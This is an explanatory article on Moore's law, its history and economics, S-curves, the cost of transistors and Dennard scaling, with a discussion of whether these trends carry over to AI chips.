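# Moore's law, cycles in computing, and whether they repeat for AI hardware

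## What Moore's law and technology cycles are

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on the most economical computer chip doubles regularly, at first every year and later about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, who forecast this in 1965. Since then, computing has gone through several technology cycles, in which a technology rises, improves quickly and then slows until another takes over its role. Observers' estimates of a cycle's length range from 7 to 30 years, largely because they measured different things. Observers also disagree about the cycle length for AI chips, the processors that companies design or mainly sell for training and running AI models.

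### Transistors, chips and process generations

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. In the type that modern chips use, an electrode called the gate turns the current on and off in a short channel of silicon below it. Processors use billions of these switches to calculate and to store data. Around 1960, engineers still wired transistors and other parts, such as resistors, together by hand. An integrated circuit, or chip, has the parts and their wiring on a single piece of silicon. Fairchild Semiconductor announced the first silicon chip, which had four transistors, in 1961, as the lithography engineer Chris Mack recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. Manufacturers make all chips with lithography, a printing process in which light shines through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating on a disc of silicon, called a wafer. The pattern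 becomes a layer of the circuit.

A chip factory prints all the transistors on a wafer together, so its costs depend far more on the area of silicon than on the number of transistors in that area. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) compared making chips to selling real estate, and said the price had stayed near a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the industry. If an acre costs the same and each transistor takes up half the area, each transistor costs half as much. Manufacturers had to improve production to keep the price per acre steady. According to Mack in IEEE Spectrum, the share of usable chips rose from about 20% in the 1970s to between 80 and 90%, and lithography machines that cost 100 times as much as they had 35 years earlier also printed wafers 100 times as fast.

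Smaller transistors also switched faster, and the wires between them were shorter. For nearly thirty years engineers could lower the voltage along with the size, so a square millimetre of smaller, faster transistors gave off no more heat than before. This rule is called Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, and it broke down in the 2000s.

Chipmakers shrink transistors in steps, and each step is called a process generation, or "node". They usually aimed to double the number of transistors per unit of area with each generation. To do this, they had to halve the area of each transistor, which means making its length and width √½, or about 0.71, times as long, a reduction of about 30%. Intel brought out a new generation roughly every three years at first, and later every two to get ahead of its competitors, as Moore recalled.

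Chipmakers once named each generation after a real length on the chip, such as 130 nanometres (billionths of a metre), but the numbers in the names have since shrunk faster than the lengths. According to industry roadmap figures in Surf Wiki, a "5 nm" chip has gates 18 nm long that repeat every 51 nm, and its closest wires repeat every 30 nm. *The Node Is Nonsense* describes a proposal to replace the label with the gate and wire spacings, which together limit how small a transistor's area can be.

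### Three things people call Moore's law

Moore forecast the number of components per chip. Many people now use "Moore's law" to mean that a dollar buys more computing each year. Others apply the name to exponential progress in general, and Moore noted with some reserve that it had come to cover "nearly any exponential change in technology". In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Ilkka Tuomi traced the same shift in meaning from manufacturing costs to processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development.

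The familiar doubling time of 18 months comes from this drift. Moore held that the number of components on a chip doubled every 24 months. Peter Denning and Ted Lewis explain in Communications of the ACM that Moore's Intel colleague David House argued that speed doubled every 18 months, because the chips' clocks were getting faster too.

Transistor density can keep growing at a steady rate even when the cost per transistor stops falling as quickly. Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore’s Law* lists the process generations of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, from 2004 to 2020. By those figures, transistors per square millimetre doubled about every three years, both before 2011 and after. The price per transistor fell by about 14% a year up to 2011 and by less than 4% a year from then on. It rose by 20% with the "5 nm" generation of 2020, which needed a new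 and very expensive kind of lithography machine. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) dates the slowdown in price declines to around 2012. These figures are hard to reconcile with Scientific American's *Moore's Law and the Future of Solid-State Electronics*, which gave the long-run fall as more than 30% a year over fifty years and forecast as much again.

Yet computing can get cheaper even when transistors do not. The chipmaker Nvidia is the largest seller of graphics processing units (GPUs), programmable chips that do many similar calculations at once. Its 2016 P100 sold for $5,700 and its 2022 H100 for $34,000, but the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Engineers measure computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations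 on numbers with a fractional part, and a chip's speed in FLOP/s. Speed per dollar is called price-performance. Denser transistors supplied some of the H100's gain. More came from designs suited to AI arithmetic and from the use of less precise numbers, since a chip does roughly twice as many operations per second at half the precision.

In *Moore's Law, past and future*, on Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones judges each meaning of Moore's law separately. He thinks the doubling of components has ended, because density has grown markedly more slowly since 2020. Computing power still rises by other routes, though he suspects that those will bring diminishing returns. He finds the law unhelpful as a symbol of technical progress in general, because at any given time some technologies are speeding up while others stand still.

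### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity that grows by a fraction *g* each year reaches (1 + *g*)^*T* times its starting size after *T* years. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

For growth of 41% a year, ln 2 is 0.693 and ln 1.41 is 0.344, so *T* is about two years. The computation used to train the leading language models has grown much faster, by a factor of five a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. In this case *g* is 4 and 1 + *g* is 5, so *T* is 0.693 / 1.609, or 0.43 years, about 5.2 months.

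Small errors in the growth rate become large over time. In Soft Machines, Jones describes computing power from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s as growing 50% a year and doubling every two years, but these figures do not quite agree. Growth of 50% a year doubles computing power in 1.7 years. Over two decades, it produces a 3,300-fold increase, while doubling every two years produces a thousandfold increase.

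Exponential improvement can be fast or slow. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) cites yearly improvement rates from 3.1% to 65% for different technologies, all of which count as Moore's law in its loosest meaning.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 23 years | 1.4-fold | slowest technology in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* |
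| 41% | 2 years | 31-fold | components per chip, Moore's later pace |
| 65% | 17 months | 150-fold | fastest technology in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024-fold | components per chip, Moore's first pace |
| 400% | 5.2 months | 9.8 million-fold | training computation, if the pace since 2020 held |

The measured growth rate also depends on the years chosen. Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Its guide to AI chips gives a slower rate since the early 2010s, with a doubling roughly every 2.5 years, or 32% a year. Performance per dollar hardly rose from 2023 until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. With such a short and uneven record, the 49% estimate could easily have come out higher or lower.

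### S-curves, and why a chain of them looks straight

Most technologies do not grow exponentially for long. They start slowly, then improve fast, then level off towards a limit, and the graph looks like a stretched letter S. The textbook chapter Forecasting and Management of Technology's *Growth Models* treats this as the normal case and Moore's law as an exception so far. The simplest equation for it is

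d*n*/d*t* = *a n* (1 − *n*/*N*)

where *n* is the level reached, *N* the ceiling and *a* the initial growth rate. Denning and Lewis, in Communications of the ACM, derive it for the spread of a product: every user wins over others, until few people remain to win over. The same curve can describe a machine that approaches a physical limit. While *n* is small the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. At half the ceiling the curve stops getting steeper, and this is its inflection point. Denning and Lewis describe growth up to there as exponential, which is generous, since the yearly percentage has by then dropped to half of what it was at the start.

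If a new technology arrives every seven years, each with a ceiling ten times as high as the one before, the best performance on the market rises tenfold every seven years, even though each technology levels off. That is a doubling every 2.1 years, very close to Moore's later pace. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by a fixed factor, steady exponential growth is a straight line. This chain of technologies would make a staircase with rounded steps, and with few data points nobody could tell it from the line. *The real cost of sequencing* explains the computer industry's long exponential trends this way, as many S-curves on top of one another.

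*Moore's law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) tests whether chip density rose in steps, by fitting several curves to the densest chip of each year from Fairchild and Intel between 1959 and 2013. Two S-curves, with midpoints in 1979 and 2008, fitted better than Moore's law with one change of pace. Six S-curves, each lasting 7 to 11 years, fitted better still. In each of the six, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for three or more. The same data therefore show waves about 30 years apart or waves of about 9 years, depending on how many curves are fitted. The six-curve fit is somewhat suspect because it has 18 adjustable numbers for at most 55 yearly values, and the search procedure favoured flat stretches. Selling chips in generations will also produce steps of some kind, however the underlying technology develops.

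A series of S-curves sustains steady exponential growth only while new curves keep starting. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) proved this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* for evenly staggered S-curves that multiply one another, as better chips and better software might. While all the curves are in their early stages, their growth rates add up. As each curve flattens, the combined rate drops, so with five curves it falls from five units to four, then three. After the last inflection point, the product levels off.

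That point is hard to identify in advance. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take humans. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this length doubles about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Ge and colleagues fitted a single S-curve to 15 leading models from the same record and estimated an inflection point in June 2025, but acknowledged that the data could not rule out continued exponential growth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which is newer than any of those 15 models, reached about 12 hours. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that was more than half of what the old trend implied for the end of 2026. Estimates for such long tasks are rough, but growth had plainly not slowed when the S-curve predicted it would.

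### Interval, lead time and lifetime

People use "the cycle" to mean three different lengths of time. The interval is the time from the start of one dominant technology to the start of the next. The lead time is the time from a first working demonstration to mass production. The lifetime is how long a trend holds its usual rate before it slows.

Historians could give different but correct cycle lengths for the same technology if they measured between different events. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory demonstrates a memory chip in 1970. Factories begin mass production in 1988, and the chip displaces an older type in most computers. A newer type displaces it there in 1995, but car and camera makers keep buying it, and its capacity keeps doubling every two years until 2018. The lead time from demonstration to mass production is 18 years, the interval between displacements is 7 years,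 and the lifetime from mass production to the end of doubling is 30 years.

The lengths constrain each other a little. If the newer type also took 18 years to get from laboratory to factory, it was already working in the laboratory in 1977, eleven years before the chip it would displace went into mass production. When technologies replace each other at short intervals but each has a long lead time, the next one, and perhaps the one after it, already exists in rough form.

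Real cases mix these lengths too. The often-quoted ten years or so between new kinds of computer, from mainframe to smartphone, is an interval. Dennard scaling's run of nearly thirty years is a lifetime. Deep-ultraviolet lithography, which prints chips with short-wavelength laser light, had a lead time of roughly a decade. According to Burg and Ausubel, researchers demonstrated it in 1982 and chipmakers adopted it during the 1990s. It then remained the industry's leading method until about 2020.

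Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading AI chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model (one of the largest of its day) trained on it. This is the working life of a single product rather than a technology cycle, since the next product is often another GPU from the same company.

The question of whether AI hardware repeats the earlier pattern can mean two things. The first is whether transistor counts, or computing per dollar, will keep growing at their past rate, and for how many more years. The second is when another technology will replace the GPU, and whether that technology is already running in a laboratory.

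## Moore's forecast of 1965 and how it was kept

In April 1965 the trade magazine *Electronics* published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, a four-page article by Gordon Moore, who then ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor. Moore forecast that by 1975 the cheapest way to make electronics would be to put 65,000 components on each chip (Moore, 1965). In 1965 the cheapest option was about 50 per chip. According to *Moore's Law@50* (Laws, 2015), the article began as an internal document that Moore wrote to encourage Fairchild's customers to use the most advanced chips in their new computers. Those customers could still wire separate transistors together instead, so his argument was mostly about cost.

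### The curve of cost per component

Moore plotted the manufacturing cost per component against the number of components on a chip and got a U-shaped curve. The cost per component falls at first because the silicon and packaging cost nearly the same for a chip with ten components as for one with five. It rises later because a random flaw in a working part ruins the chip, and a circuit with more components is more likely to have one. The yield, which is the share of chips that work, drops, so the cost of the failed chips is spread over fewer working ones.

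Harry Knowles of the electrical manufacturer Westinghouse had already described such a curve as the product of two simpler ones, according to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*. One is the cost per component if every chip worked, and the other is the effect of yield. In a simplified version, every chip costs *K* to make, whether it works or not, and flaws strike at random, on average once in every *m* components. The chance that a chip with *n* components has no flaw is then e^(−*n*/*m*), and each usable component costs

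*c* = (*K*/*n*) × e^(*n*/*m*)

The cost per component is lowest when *n* equals *m*. If a chip costs $1 to make and *m* is 50, a component costs 12 cents on a chip with 10 components, 5.4 cents on one with 50 and 27 cents on one with 200.

The minimum moves when engineers reduce the number of flaws, or shrink the components so that each is less likely to contain one. If flaws per component fall to a twentieth, *m* rises from 50 to 1,000. The cost per component is then lowest on a chip with 1,000 components, at 0.27 cents each. Moore expected the minimum to reach about 1,000 components in 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component. The simplified version gives a twentieth, so to match Moore's figure, each chip would have to cost twice as much to make.

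Moore saw no fundamental obstacle to a yield of 100%. Packages cost so much more than the silicon inside them that manufacturers had little reason to improve yields, but he thought they could do so without new research, through engineering alone. His forecast did not depend on smaller transistors. Manufacturers could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch, so about 65,000 would fit on a quarter of a square inch. The economist Kenneth Flamm notes that Moore did not foresee how quickly new process generations would arrive. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2021) treats those generations as the main source of the later fall in costs.

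### Ten doublings from five points

Moore took the lowest point of the cost curve for several years and plotted the number of components there on a logarithmic scale. The points lay close to a straight line that doubled every year. From a single transistor in 1959 to 64 components in 1965 is six doublings in six years, and ten more give

64 × 2^10 = 65,536

Moore's figures are a little rougher than this. Fifty components doubled ten times would be about 51,000, and his estimate of 1,000 for 1970 is half the value on the line.

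Moore drew the line through five points, which the Computer History Museum's *1965* dates from 1959 to 1964. Mollick (2006), whose history draws on interviews with Moore, adds that the last point was a product Fairchild was still developing. Moore was confident about the next few years but called the ten-year rate "a bit more uncertain". In 1964 he had heard Knowles predict that a wafer would hold 250,000 logic gates by 1974, and had thought it ridiculous because Fairchild was struggling to fit more than a handful. He later called his own forecast a lucky extrapolation.

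The forecast came close to the truth in 1975, but the record has gaps. Moore's graph from that year shows no chips from 1965 to 1968. He explained in 1979 that hardly any chips from those years had come near the limit of what was possible, and Mollick infers that they would have fallen below the line. The point for 1975 was a charge-coupled device, a new type of memory chip that stores data as packets of electric charge. These memories failed in the market because natural background radiation disturbed them. The forecast was therefore a good guide to the best chips manufacturers could make, but a poorer guide to what they sold between 1965 and 1975.

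### The revision of 1975

In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, a talk he gave after moving to Intel, Moore (1975) attributed sixteen years of doubling to larger chips, finer features and what he called "device and circuit cleverness".

| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Equivalent doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32 | 5.0 |
| Cleverer design | about 100 | 6.7 |
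| All together | about 65,000 | 16 |

He could measure chip areas and line widths. Line widths had shrunk from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. He attributed whatever these two factors did not explain to cleverness, so his estimate of cleverness includes any error in the other two. The explanation is still plausible, because much of the area of early chips went to wiring and to barriers that kept components from interfering with each other, and designers had learned to use that space.

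A designer can only remove wasted space once, and the charge-coupled memory had almost none left, because charge passed directly between electrodes and the array needed no internal contacts. Moore thought clever design could add another factor of four at most, or two more doublings. He expected chips to keep getting larger, since manufacturers could go on reducing defects. He also expected lines to keep getting finer, at least down to a micrometre.

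Without cleverness, the other two sources had supplied 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 21 months. Moore forecast that by the end of the 1970s components per chip would double about every two years. In effect, cleverness was one of several S-curves, and it was flattening. Charge-coupled memories failed, so the last gains from cleverness did not arrive, and Mollick finds that the pace slowed almost at once, earlier than Moore had expected. Moore was right about the new rate, but chips had fewer components than he forecast.

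Larger chips have contributed much less since then. The Chip Letter compares Intel's 8080 processor of the mid-1970s, at 20 square millimetres, with Apple's M1 Max of 2021, at 425. Chip area doubled about 4.4 times over that period, while a two-year pace would give 23 doublings in transistor count. Most of the remaining doublings had to come from smaller features, so the second version of Moore's law depended far more on lithography than the first.

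### From forecast to schedule

Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology and a friend of Moore's, coined the name "Moore's law" in the 1970s. Robert Noyce, Intel's other founder, made it widely known. In 1977 Noyce wrote articles for *Science* and *Scientific American* that reused Moore's graph from 1975. According to Mollick, Noyce's readers missed the important detail that Moore had plotted only the most complex chips of their day.

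Few people treated the forecast as a plan at this stage. Moore told Mollick of his 1975 revision, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it". Mollick argues that competition in memory chips fixed the pace soon afterwards. The main product was DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. One company's DRAM could replace another's, and costs fell steeply with volume, so whoever sold a new generation first could undercut everyone who came later. From 1976 to 1979 the Japanese government paid 40% of the cost of a joint research programme for five electronics companies. For the next generation, 64-kilobit chips, most American companies tried to introduce techniques that they would also need for the generation after that, and ran into delays. The Japanese companies improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they had three-quarters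 of the world's DRAM sales.

Before Japanese companies entered the market, a delay at the leading American companies would have delayed the whole generation of chips. Afterward, a company lost its market if it was late, and could also lose it by attempting too large a step. Mollick fitted a curve to 43 DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months. Capacity per chip grew faster. Flamm describes a new generation every three years with four times the bits, or a doubling every 18 months, which was possible because chips also got larger and their designs improved.

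Intel adopted a two-year schedule for new process generations while it was behind the memory makers. It left the DRAM business in 1985, and by Flamm's comparison of launch dates it trailed them by two years in 1989 and by three in 1991. It brought out a new generation every two years while they took three, and caught up in 1997. Going by these dates, the faster schedule started as a way to catch up, although Moore remembered it as a way to get ahead of competitors. From 2007, Intel marketed the schedule as "tick-tock", moving its existing processor design to a new process generation in one year and bringing out a new design in the next.

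A shared timetable helped the rest of the industry move to a new process generation every two years. Each generation needs new lenses, light-sensitive coatings, measuring instruments and design software from different companies, and a supplier gains little by being ready before the others. In the early 1990s Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers, sponsored a roadmap that set common dates. It grew into the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which covered suppliers and chipmakers worldwide. New generations arrived every two years from the mid-1990s, although later editions of the roadmap moved the start of the two-year cycle to 1998.

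The international roadmap ended in 2016, when the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems replaced it. Flamm puts the effective end earlier, reporting that the last official edition, in 2012, was incomplete and that Intel and others withdrew at about that time. The successor still publishes forecasts for lithography, materials and measurement, but the two-year schedule that the old roadmap coordinated had already broken down.

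### How far the forecast fulfilled itself

Many writers, including the Computer History Museum and Laws, call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, and some of the evidence for this is good. Craig Barrett, then Intel's chief executive, described the law in 2002 as "a fundamental expectation that everybody at Intel buys into". Flamm credits the roadmap with speeding up the whole industry for more than a decade. If suppliers all prepare for the same date because they believe in it, they are more likely to meet it.

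The forecast cannot have been self-fulfilling in its first ten years, however, because hardly anyone was planning by it. The roadmap's effect is also hard to separate from that of competition, since Intel had chosen a two-year schedule before the roadmap existed. Part of the law's apparent accuracy comes from people revising it. They have given the doubling time as 12, 18, 24 and 26 months, and applied it to components, speed or density. Mollick regards these versions as several laws that replaced one another as the industry changed.

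Plans also failed when the engineering or the economics got harder. In 2005 Intel expected manufacturers to move to wafers 450 millimetres across at the "22 nm" generation, which would have cut the cost of processing each square millimetre. Intel reached that generation in 2012 without them, and nobody had introduced them by 2020. Even if the roadmap was the only reason the time between generations fell from three years to two, it could not keep it at two. A shared expectation probably made the industry faster for a time, but engineering and economics still limited the pace.

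### More researchers for each doubling

A steady doubling time can hide a growing effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this effort for Moore's law from 1971 to 2014. They define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

For the growth rate, they used a constant doubling of transistors per processor every two years. They give this as 35% a year compounded continuously, which equals 41% compounded yearly. For the number of researchers, they added up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers and divided the total by the average income of men with university degrees. A company that spends $10 million on research in a year when such a graduate earns $100,000 counts as having 100 effective researchers, whether it spends the money on salaries or machines.

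The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Because growth did not change, productivity per researcher fell to one-eighteenth, a decline of 6.8% a year, or about half every ten years. The increase in researchers depends on which spending is included. When Bloom and colleagues included only the share of each company's spending that matched its semiconductor patents, the increase was 8-fold. When they included all the spending of specialist chipmakers and gave conglomerates less weight, it was 26-fold. For Intel alone it was 347-fold, but that figure is a poor guide to the industry because in 1971 Intel was three years old and did 0.4% of the research.

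"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If some researchers duplicate each other's work, effective research effort grows more slowly than their number, and productivity fell less than the paper estimates. With an exponent of ¾, one of the alternatives the paper tests, an 18-fold rise counts as about 9-fold. An error in the growth rate would probably have the opposite effect. If Moore's law had already slowed by 2014, productivity fell even further than estimated.

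Guzey, Rischel and colleagues make the sharpest criticism in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, where they object that the result follows from how one defines an idea. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as something that raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, each researcher in 2014 produced about 64,000 times as much as one in 1971. This second definition is not much help with Moore's law, though, because a thousand extra transistors would have transformed a chip in 1971 but would hardly matter on one with a billion. Guzey and colleagues accept that the definition of an idea is irrelevant to the narrower question of whether a constant number of researchers can keep up exponential growth.

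Guzey and colleagues also tried to explain away the 18-fold rise by adjusting the number of researchers. Leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors reduces the rise to 8-fold, as Bloom and colleagues had found. Guzey and colleagues then suppose that half of the remaining research had nothing to do with making chips denser, which reduces it to 4-fold. If the most talented people had also moved into software, a typical chip researcher might have had a quarter as many ideas, which would cancel the rest of the rise. Bloom and colleagues had tried to allow for talent by measuring spending, since less able researchers should earn less. Guzey and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that pay follows ability so closely.

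These adjustments are guesses, and Guzey and colleagues call it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers per doubling stayed constant. In their reply of September 2021, Bloom and colleagues asked whether anyone believed that the same number of equally able researchers had worked on Moore's law in 1975 and 2005. The number of researchers per doubling does seem to have risen, but the increase could easily be 8-fold or less.

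Better chips attracted more buyers, and the growing sales paid for the extra effort and new factories that the next generation required. The cost of factories rose even faster than the cost of research. According to a rule named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, the cost of a new chip factory doubles every four years. The trend could therefore slow for lack of customers before it reached any physical limit.

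### The slowdown in transistor counts

Flamm dates the end of the two-year schedule to Intel's "14 nm" generation of 2014. Intel expected its next generation no earlier than late 2019, about five years later, and acknowledged the end of "tick-tock" in its annual report for 2016. By this measure, the schedule that Intel began around 1990 lasted about 25 years. The two-year doubling that Moore forecast in 1975 lasted nearly forty years, though not at a perfectly even pace.

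The newest evidence comes from a database of processors built by Jonathan Koomey, who studies the efficiency of computing, and colleagues at MIT. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) gave the first results in October 2026, covering CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run most programs, from 1975 to 2025. Koomey took the geometric mean of transistors per chip for each year, fitted a trend line, and compared it with a doubling every two years. He concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing".

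Koomey's method measures something somewhat different from what Moore forecast. An average over a year's processors can grow more slowly because companies sell more small, cheap chips, even while the largest keep growing. A single trend line over fifty years shows the average pace but not when it changed. Our World in Data's chart of processors up to 2020, which The Chip Letter cites, still looks close to straight on a logarithmic scale. Growth rates may also differ between CPUs and GPUs, and Koomey's database covers both.

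Few people now dispute the slowdown, but estimates of its size differ widely. TSMC was still doubling density about every three years in 2020, and Jones dates the slowdown from then. If density doubles once per generation, Intel's five-year gap implies a much sharper break from 2014. Over ten years, a doubling every two years multiplies density by 32, a doubling every three years by 10, and a doubling every five years by 4.

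Some of the public argument over whether Moore's law still holds comes from people meaning different things by it. In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that Moore's law was dead, and Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, said that it was "alive and well". Nvidia buys its chips from manufacturers, while Intel makes most of its own. Both could be right if Huang meant the cost of a transistor and Gelsinger meant the number that fit on a chip.

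### Whether transistors still get cheaper

Flamm splits the cost of a transistor into two parts:

cost per transistor = cost per area of good silicon × area per transistor

If the cost per area stays constant and each generation halves the area of a transistor, the cost per transistor falls by 21% a year with three-year generations and by 29% with two-year generations. Manufacturers kept the cost per area nearly constant partly by moving to larger wafers whenever new processes had raised it too much. They last did so around 2002, when they moved to 300-millimetre wafers.

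Intel published its own version of this calculation in 2015, with every value set to 1 for the generation of 2002. Flamm read these figures off Intel's chart:

| Year | Generation | Cost per area | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 130 nm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2006 | 65 nm | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 2010 | 32 nm | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 2012 | 22 nm | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
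| 2014 | 14 nm | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The cost per unit of area rose two and a half times, but transistors still got about 17% cheaper each year because their area shrank faster than that cost rose. Flamm is wary of the figures because transistor area shrank by exactly 38% in each of the five generations up to 2012, which looks more like an assumed trend than a set of measurements.

By contrast, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which buy their chips from contract manufacturers, complained that costs had stopped falling as they used to. A marketing director at Samsung's contract business said that transistors had become more expensive at "14 nm". Nvidia and AMD skipped the "20 nm" generation for their graphics chips and waited five years for the next one. Flamm thinks that buyers' cost estimates often include the fixed cost of designing a chip, which Intel's figures probably leave out.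 Designing an advanced chip cost less than $30 million in 2004 and about $270 million in 2014. A design cost of $270 million adds $2.70 to each chip if the company sells 100 million of them, and $270 if it sells one million. A new generation can therefore make transistors cheaper for a large seller and more expensive for a small one.

Market prices also point to a slowdown. Memory chip prices fell by more than 20 to 30% a year for most of their history, but generally by half that or less from 2011 to 2016, when Korean DRAM prices hardly fell at all. The official American price index for microprocessors fell by about 50% a year in the late 1990s, but by 3% a year between 2011 and 2015.

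*Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute* reports that the economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argue that the official index is misleading. The statisticians followed the list price of each product and treated every new chip as a separate item. If a company leaves the price of its old chip unchanged and sells a much faster one for the same price, buyers get more for each dollar but the index does not move.

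Flamm tried to avoid this problem with a regression on Intel's list prices from 1996 to 2014. For each pair of neighbouring price lists, he estimated how much of the difference in price came from features such as clock speed, memory and number of processor cores, and counted the rest as a true change in price. Prices measured by this method still fell much more slowly after 2010. He suspects that studies which find no slowdown have left out features that affect a chip's price. To illustrate this, he simulated a market in which the true price fell by $10, and a regression that included only the chips' speed estimated a fall of $75.

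Flamm's evidence for the years up to 2016 is more convincing than Intel's own cost figures, because several kinds of chip and several price indexes agree. It does not cover the newest generations, but TSMC's prices, which rose with the "5 nm" generation, continue the pattern up to 2020. On this evidence, density kept rising after the cost per transistor stopped falling, even though falling costs had been the reason for Moore's forecast. A chip with twice as many transistors used to cost about the same as the one before it. If the price per transistor stays the same, that chip costs twice as much, and buyers have to find it worth the higher price.

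## Clock speeds and Dennard scaling, 1974 to the mid-2000s

Until the early 2000s, each new generation of chips gave buyers faster processors as well as cheaper transistors. Old programs ran faster on new chips without rewriting. A processor works in steps timed by a clock signal, and its clock speed is the number of ticks per second, which engineers now measure in billions, or gigahertz (GHz). According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), the performance of a single processor grew by more than 50% a year for 16 years, or at least 650-fold in total. Clock speeds then levelled off near 4 GHz because faster chips would have overheated.

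### The scaling rule of 1974

Dennard (1981) recalled that IBM formed a small group in 1970 to take advantage of expected improvements in lithography. Other researchers studied how transistors behave when they shrink before 1974. The Computer History Museum's *Scaling of IC Process Design Rules Quantified* lists a 1962 report and a 1972 paper co-written by Carver Mead. The industry adopted the scaling rules that Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) published in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*.

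If engineers shorten only the channel of a transistor, the gate loses some control over the current and the transistor turns on at too low a voltage. Dennard and colleagues avoided this by dividing every dimension, including the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate, by the same factor *k*. They also divided the voltages by *k* and multiplied the concentration of added impurities in the silicon by *k*. The electric field, which is voltage divided by distance, then stays the same.

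The gate and the channel form a capacitor, which has to fill with charge before the transistor switches. Its capacitance *C* is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulator. The area falls to 1/*k*² and the thickness to 1/*k*, so *C* falls to 1/*k*. The voltage *V* and the current *I* also fall to 1/*k*. The delay is the time the current takes to deliver the charge:

delay = *C* × *V* / *I*, which falls to (1/*k* × 1/*k*) / (1/*k*) = 1/*k*

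power per transistor = *V* × *I*, which falls to 1/*k*²

power per area = power per transistor × transistors per area, which stays at 1/*k*² × *k*² = 1

The National Research Council gives 1.4 as the typical value of *k* for one process generation. At that value, transistors switch 1.4 times as fast, each uses half as much power, and twice as many fit in the same area.

Dennard and colleagues tested the rule with *k* = 5 by comparing a transistor that had a channel 5 micrometres long and an insulator 100 nanometres thick to one with a 1-micrometre channel and a 20-nanometre insulator. The two gave nearly the same curves of current against voltage when the smaller transistor's curves were plotted on scales five times finer, though electrons moved about 10% less easily in it. The group also made transistors with channels of only 0.5 micrometres. Chipmakers reached their 0.5-micrometre generation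 in the mid-1990s (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005, *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*), about twenty years later.

Shrinking the wires did not make them faster. A wire that is *k* times shorter, narrower and thinner has *k* times the resistance and 1/*k* of the capacitance, so a signal takes as long as before to travel along it. As transistors got faster, wires accounted for a growing share of the total delay.

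### Faster clocks than the rule allowed

Chipmakers followed the rule only loosely. From the early 1980s to the mid-1990s they kept the supply voltage at 5 volts so that new chips would work with existing equipment. They could do this because they had switched to CMOS circuits, which draw current almost only when they change state. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that a CMOS processor used about a tenth of the power of a similar one built with the older circuits.

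From the 0.5-micrometre generation on, voltage fell in proportion to size, from 5 volts to about 1.3 volts at 130 nm. Strict Dennard scaling therefore lasted about a decade. The usual figure of thirty years refers to the whole period in which smaller transistors allowed faster clocks without too much heat. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, found that over the long run voltage had fallen only with the square root of channel length. The figures from Horowitz and colleagues fit this well, since feature size fell to a fifteenth between the 2-micrometre and 130 nm generations while voltage fell to about a quarter.

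Clock speeds doubled with each generation, although the scaling rule accounts for a factor of only 1.4. Designers gained the rest mainly by pipelining, which splits the handling of an instruction into many short steps. In the late 1980s a clock tick lasted 60 to 90 times as long as the delay of a simple standard circuit, and by 2003 or 2004 it lasted 12 to 25 times as long.

Every extra tick costs energy. The energy to switch a transistor is proportional to *C* × *V*², which under Dennard scaling falls to 1/*k*³. If the clock doubles and *k*² as many transistors fit in the same area, power per area changes by

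(1/*k*³) × 2 × *k*² = 2/*k*

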